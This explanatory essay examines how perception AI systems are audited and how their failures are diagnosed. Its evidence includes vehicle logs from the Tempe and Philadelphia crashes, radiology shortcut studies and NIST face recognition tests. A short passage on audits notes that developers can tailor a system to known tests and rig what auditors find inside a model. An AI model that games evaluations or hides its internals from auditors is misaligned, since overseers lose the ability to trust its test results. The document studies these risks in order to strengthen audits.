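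Thobani and colleagues compared ways of mapping units between copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Matching units almost one to one was too strict and missed similarities between the same layers of different copies. A very flexible mapping matched these layers well but also made different layers look alike. The best mapping took account of the formula that each unit applies to its input, and it predicted well while still distinguishing different layers. Avitan and Golan had found that flexible fitting makes models harder to tell apart, but Thobani and colleagues suggest that a mapping suited to the mechanism can avoid this problem.

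Superposition also complicates comparisons between networks, because two networks can represent identical features but pack them into their units differently. Liu and colleagues calculated how this affects scores from representational similarity analysis. If each network packs the same *n* features randomly into *m* units, the expected score is about *m*/*n* when *m* is much smaller than *n*. For 1,000 features in 100 units, this is about 0.1, even though the networks share every feature. In simulations, some pairs that shared only part of their features scored higher than pairs that shared them all, because the partly matching pairs packed their features less tightly.

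Random packing is a worst case, since networks with similar designs may pack features in similar ways. Even so, a low similarity score doesn't show that a system and a person pick up different things. The two can also score high while working differently, as Dujmović and colleagues demonstrated with a network that relied on small patches of pixels.

Networks can also reach similar results by different steps. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, give the example of sorting objects by shape and then by colour, which produces the same groups as sorting them in the opposite order. They compared four large vision models layer by layer, using the pictures that each layer placed closest together. Layers at similar depths tended to match, except in a model trained to predict the next pixel. All four models initially grouped pictures largely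 by simple properties such as colour and texture. The two classifiers mostly dropped this information by their final layers, while the other two, including DINOv2, kept it.

This matters for the claim that capable systems converge on one representation, because comparing only their most similar layers would miss such differences. In practice, a hospital that needs a system to respond to slight colour changes in a slide should be wary of using a classifier's final layer, which may have discarded that information.

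### Do audits need internal access?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. They cite several benefits of greater access, but the evidence from machine perception is much stronger for some than for others.

Internal access helps an auditor find failures because gradients make it far easier to build adversarial examples and metamers. An outsider who builds these images on an open model may never find failures specific to the commercial model being audited. Internal access also lets an auditor train the system further. If a radiology system that never mentions a certain tumour learns to report it after a handful of examples, it probably already had most of the necessary information.

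Popular attribution maps, which are meant to explain a network's answer, turned out not to depend on the network. Probes for mirages have shown a modest correlation, and feature visualisations can be misleading even when nobody has tampered with them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability methods are imperfect and that nobody knows how to scale up a thorough analysis of a network. They rightly argue that such an analysis could rule out whole classes of failure, which testing examples one by one can't do, but nobody has yet done this for the perception systems that people rely on today.

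They also write that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions. The 3/*n* bound does assume that the test images come from the same supply as the images in use, but no interpretability result described here provides a comparable limit on a system's error rate.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the results of black-box tests are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. This guarantee covers only the inputs the auditor tried, and it holds only if the developer provides the version customers get. A developer can tailor a system's answers to known tests, and the doughnut circuit shows that a developer could also rig what an auditor finds inside. An auditor with both black-box and internal access can check the two sets of findings against each other, for instance by testing whether a unit that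 supposedly detects doughnuts responds to photographs of them.

Developers can give auditors access to a model without handing over its weights. Casper and colleagues describe letting auditors run analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the model, or having them work at the developer's premises. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

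At present, internal methods are most useful for suggesting what to test from outside. For the pneumonia classifier that relied on which hospital an image came from, a map that highlighted the metal token would have been a reason to erase the token and run the classifier again. A changed diagnosis would have been evidence that the token mattered, whether or not the map was reliable.

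## Evidence from driving, radiology and face recognition

A perception system in daily use receives images that nobody chose for a test. When a car fails, investigators can often obtain its logs, which record sensor readings and the software's intermediate results. In radiology, the evidence comes more from X-rays taken at hospitals that supplied no training data, and in face recognition it comes more from an official test of submitted software.

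### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo with cameras, radar and lidar. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she looked down for about five of the six seconds before the crash.

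The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's logs to reconstruct how the system classified the pedestrian and the path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | standing still |
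| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its way |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects in its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was normally to travel along the lane. The system assigned no goal to an object classified as "other", so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions. Each time it reclassified the woman, it therefore ignored the earlier positions that showed she was walking steadily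 across the road.

Labelling her a pedestrian might not have been enough either. The system assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians who were not at a crosswalk, so it could predict that they would cross only from the speeds it observed while their label stayed the same.

When the system predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding it would have required harder braking than the design allowed. The software then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was concerned about false alarms. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit the pedestrian.

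The car would have had just enough room to stop if the system had correctly predicted her path 2.6 seconds before impact. At that point it labelled her a bicycle, which was nearly right, but predicted the wrong path. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s², and the braking could build up by 5 m/s² each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. Starting from 45 mph (20.1 m/s), the car would cover about 26 metres in that time and slow to 15.2 m/s. It would then need another 15.2² / (2 × 7), or 16.5 metres, to stop. The total, about 42 metres, is the distance the car covered in 2.1 seconds at full speed.

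### What the logs added

According to the logs, the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and reported no sensor faults, though better sensors might have produced steadier labels. She first becomes visible in the forward video about two seconds before impact, so someone who had only this video and the car's movements could reasonably conclude that the system had failed to detect her in the dark.

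According to the logs, the car slowed slightly, from 44.7 to 43.8 mph, for a right turn the system had planned at the next junction. The system had not yet predicted any collision. Without the logs, an outside observer could easily mistake the slowing for a late reaction to the woman.

The video is also a poor guide to what a person could have seen. NTSB investigators visited the site at the same time of night and found that visibility was considerably better than in the recording. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. They named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

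The logs don't record why the system kept changing its classification of the lidar data. They also came from Uber. Investigators could check the car's speed and movements against Volvo's own recorders, but those recorders didn't record the classifications.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber produced this result itself, for a crash whose details its engineers already knew. It doesn't show how the new version would handle someone who crosses at another angle or stops halfway.

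### A stationary car in Philadelphia

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) concerns two perception systems in one car, one facing the road and one facing the driver. It describes a crash in Philadelphia and a similar one in San Antonio. In the Philadelphia crash, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra at 72 mph in a motorway work zone with a 45 mph limit. Two people died. The Mustang's driver was using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road.

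The BlueCruise log covers only the last two seconds. It first shows a moving vehicle 71 metres away, probably a car that had just swerved around the Elantra. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, it shows no vehicle ahead. At 0.4 seconds, it shows a stationary vehicle 15 metres away, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. Automatic emergency braking required a 5, so the car didn't brake.

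The forward camera's detection software registered no threat at any point. Yet a picture the camera took one second before impact, saved at only 120 by 160 pixels, shows a vehicle about 100 feet ahead and what appears to be a person beside it. NTSB investigators could make out the car even at that resolution, but the log for that moment lists no vehicle.

This is good evidence of a difference between human and machine perception, but the investigators knew what they were looking for and could study the picture as long as they liked. The log is also incomplete, because the car tracked several objects at once but saved data only on the one it treated as the vehicle ahead in its lane. The car may have registered the Elantra earlier as something else.

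Even if the system had detected the Elantra sooner, BlueCruise might not have slowed down. Ford designed its cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it doesn't respond to vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford was concerned that the car might mistake signs or bridges for stopped vehicles and brake for no reason. An outside tester who saw the car drive towards a parked vehicle at 70 mph without slowing down couldn't tell whether it had missed the vehicle or ignored it by design. Repeating the test below 65 mph would help, but the sensors also work better at lower speeds, so if the car then braked, that wouldn't prove the rule had stopped it from braking at 70 mph.

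The driver-facing camera failed in a different way. For the five seconds before the crash, its software rated the driver as attentive, with high confidence, because her eyes pointed towards the windscreen. A picture from the same camera shows her holding a dark object, which resembles a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. Gaze direction is often a useful cue to attention, but here it was a shortcut in the sense used for image classifiers. The software couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in the same direction.

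The NTSB attributes the crash mainly to the driver, who was impaired by alcohol and probably distracted by her phone. It also criticises Ford for allowing BlueCruise to operate so far above the speed limit. Investigators had only two seconds of data, so they couldn't establish when the car ahead had changed lanes, and therefore how long the Elantra had been in clear view.

### Poor visibility and a school bus

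A driving system should at least detect when it can't see well and warn the driver. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" does so. The product relies on cameras alone to perceive the road and requires a driver to supervise it.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust, one of them fatal. In these crashes, Tesla's system didn't detect that its vision was impaired, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. In some, it also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis found that an update might have affected three of the nine. There may have been more such crashes, because the company's data labelling has gaps. NHTSA (2026) has since opened a more detailed investigation covering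 an estimated 3.2 million vehicles.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which asks for video and logs from each crash, detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and the time between the start of poor visibility and the warning to the driver. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise. An outside tester could measure some of this on a closed track by blowing fog across the road and timing the warning. But if no warning appears, the tester can't tell whether the system missed the fog or registered it and classified it as safe to drive in.

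In another case, an observer could easily blame perception for a different error. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a driverless Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car first stopped and sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on.

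The car had registered enough to stop and send the right question, but the person who replied answered it incorrectly. The exchange doesn't show how confident the system was about the signals, or why the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. NHTSA had already opened an investigation of Waymo after a car passed a school bus in Atlanta in September 2025, and Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles for a software update that December. The Austin exchange explains only one incident, so the others may have had different causes.

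### The hospital as a cue

Most X-ray classifiers have no comparable log, but a tester can try them on images from another hospital. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia classifier that could identify hospitals from a metal token.

Zech and colleagues combined X-rays from two hospital systems. The records indicated pneumonia in about 34% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but only about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. They measured performance with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

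On new images from the same two sources, the classifier had an AUC of 0.931, but ranking the images only by hospital gave 0.861. On images from a third source, in Indiana, the classifier's AUC fell to 0.815. Another network correctly identified which of the two original sources an image came from for more than 99.9% of the images.

A drop at a new hospital could have other causes, such as different patients or different standards for recording pneumonia. Zech and colleagues therefore changed the training data. When they selected images so that pneumonia was equally common at both sources, performance in Indiana was about the same as on the original sources. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one source, performance on the original sources rose, but the gain didn't carry over to Indiana. This is strong evidence that the classifier learned to use the hospital as a cue. A buyer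 would have to retrain the product to repeat this experiment, but can run the simpler test with images from another hospital.

Many COVID-19 classifiers had the same problem. Developers trained them on positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained such classifiers and measured an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same collections but below 0.8 on images from elsewhere.

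To look for the cause, DeGrave and colleagues used attribution maps and a program that altered X-rays to look more or less like COVID-19 cases. These pointed to text markers, the position of the patient's shoulders and the edges of the image. Since maps alone can mislead, the researchers also edited the suspected features and observed how the classifier's scores changed.

A classifier that does well at a new hospital may still not be using signs of disease, because a shortcut can work there too. For example, many hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. A classifier that recognises portable X-rays could do well at all these hospitals without detecting anything in the lungs. To rule this out, a tester would have to compare healthy and sick patients who had the same type of X-ray.

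### Race in X-rays

The hospital cue left visible traces, but in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues found that networks could predict a patient's recorded race from images in which clinical experts often couldn't identify it. Patients had usually reported their race themselves. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays, between 0.87 and 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms.

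The researchers then tested possible explanations one at a time. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the pattern of diseases with 0.61. Networks could still predict race when parts of the image were hidden, so the cue wasn't confined to one part of the body. They could also predict it after filters had removed either fine or coarse detail, so the cue wasn't confined to one of those either. Some filtered images looked almost uniformly grey to people. The researchers didn't find a single cue that explained the result, and several weak ones may have worked together.

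Networks may recognise race in X-rays partly from how hospitals take and process the images. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical settings affected the predictions of networks trained to recognise race. If patients of different races tend to have their X-rays taken in different ways, a network can learn to use that difference. Adjusting for such settings also reduced a diagnostic model's tendency to miss disease more often in some groups. This supports an explanation based partly on equipment and procedure, but doesn't rule out physical differences.

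These networks predicted race because researchers had trained them to. Their success, like that of a probe, shows that the information is present in the image, not that a diagnostic product uses it. To find out whether this information affects diagnoses, researchers have to compare a product's errors across groups.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang et al., 2025) compares radiologists with models that learn from X-rays and written reports, using chest X-rays from several countries. The models missed disease more often than radiologists did in groups such as Black and female patients, and most often in Black female patients. The models' internal representations also contained considerable information about race, sex and age. Both findings are concerning, but together they don't prove that the demographic information caused the missed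 diagnoses. A hospital can measure the difference in missed diagnoses between groups from the product's answers alone, if it has enough confirmed cases in each group.

### How NIST tests face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition software for more than two decades. Developers submit compiled programs, which NIST runs without examining their design. It runs every program on the same photographs, which the developers haven't seen, so they can't adjust their products to the test images.

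A typical program turns each face into a list of numbers and gives a similarity score for any two faces. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the program treats the two photographs as showing the same person. NIST therefore has black-box access with scores and can calculate two error rates at any threshold:

- The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold.
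- The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of one person that fall short of it.

A higher match threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so a buyer learns little about the product from a supplier who quotes only one. At a passport gate, a false match could let in someone with a stolen passport, while a false non-match delays a traveller using their own.

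Face recognition produces more false matches when it searches a larger collection. If one comparison in 100,000 produces a false match, a search through photographs of a million other people will produce about ten on average. Police who treat the top result as an identification could arrest the wrong person even when the false match rate is low.

Face recognition programs have improved quickly. In NIST's 2018 test, which used 26.6 million photographs, the best programs failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% for the best in 2014. The photographs were mostly taken by police under controlled conditions, so the result doesn't apply to a blurred still from a shop's security camera.

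### Differences between groups

An average can hide large differences between groups. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 programs on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. Government records gave each person's sex and age, and either race or country of birth.

False match rates differed most between groups. At the same threshold, many programs produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some groups as for others. In photographs from immigration applications, false match rates were highest for people from East and West Africa and from East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were also usually higher for women than for men. False non-match rates differed much less, usually by a factor of less than three.

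The differences varied in size between programs, and some of the most accurate programs had small differences or none that NIST could detect. Several programs from Chinese developers had low false match rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that training data may be part of the cause, but NIST didn't examine how the programs were trained, so it couldn't confirm this.

Suppose a program's false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for one group and 1 in 10,000 for another. Searching a million photographs of people from the same group as the person searched for would produce about 10 false matches for the first group and 100 for the second. Raising the threshold for a match would reduce both numbers, but the program would miss more true matches.

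NIST still accepts new programs and publishes results for each one, including false match rates by sex, age and region of birth. A buyer should look up the exact version on offer, because the 2019 figures describe programs that their developers may have replaced several times. The product may also differ from the submitted program, for example in how it finds and crops faces before comparing them.

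NIST also tests programs that estimate things about people from their faces without identifying them. A 2024 evaluation covered six that estimate age. The average error on one long-used set of photographs had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1, but errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. A shop therefore couldn't work out from the average error alone how often a program would let a 16-year-old girl buy alcohol.

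### What earlier tests could have found

Each kind of record answers a different part of the question.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle logs | at which stage a particular failure arose | how often it happens, and anything the car didn't save |
| X-rays from other hospitals | whether accuracy holds outside the training hospitals | which cue the classifier uses, and shortcuts that work everywhere |
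| Standard tests of face recognition | error rates that buyers can compare between products and groups | the causes, and performance on unlike photographs |

More driving on the same route was an inefficient way to find the fault in Tempe. Uber's fleet had already driven that route about 50,000 times. Even if those trips had been independent and free of this failure, the 3/*n* bound would only have put the failure rate below about one in 17,000 trips. A closed-road test in which a person pushed a bicycle across the road could have exposed the fault much sooner, especially if the tests varied the person's walking speed and angle.

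Volvo later simulated 20 such variations to test its own emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it is weak evidence about the real car, but it shows that a developer can begin testing this hazard with only 20 scenarios.

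In the Philadelphia case, the weakness was already known. Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect emergency braking of that generation to respond to a stationary vehicle under such conditions. More testing could have measured the weakness, but the owner's manual didn't state that the cruise control wouldn't respond to stationary vehicles above 65 mph, so a driver who had read all of it could still have expected the car to slow down.

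A test at a third hospital would have exposed the pneumonia classifier's reliance on its training hospitals before anyone used it on patients. The result on race was harder to anticipate because experts couldn't see the cue and had little reason to test for it. A hospital can check whether errors differ between groups without knowing the cue, but only if it records each patient's group. NIST could compare groups because its photographs came with such records.

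Crash investigations lack a comparable count of the times when nothing went wrong. Nine crashes in poor visibility could be many or few, depending on how far the cars drove in such conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for how many of those miles were driven in fog or glare.
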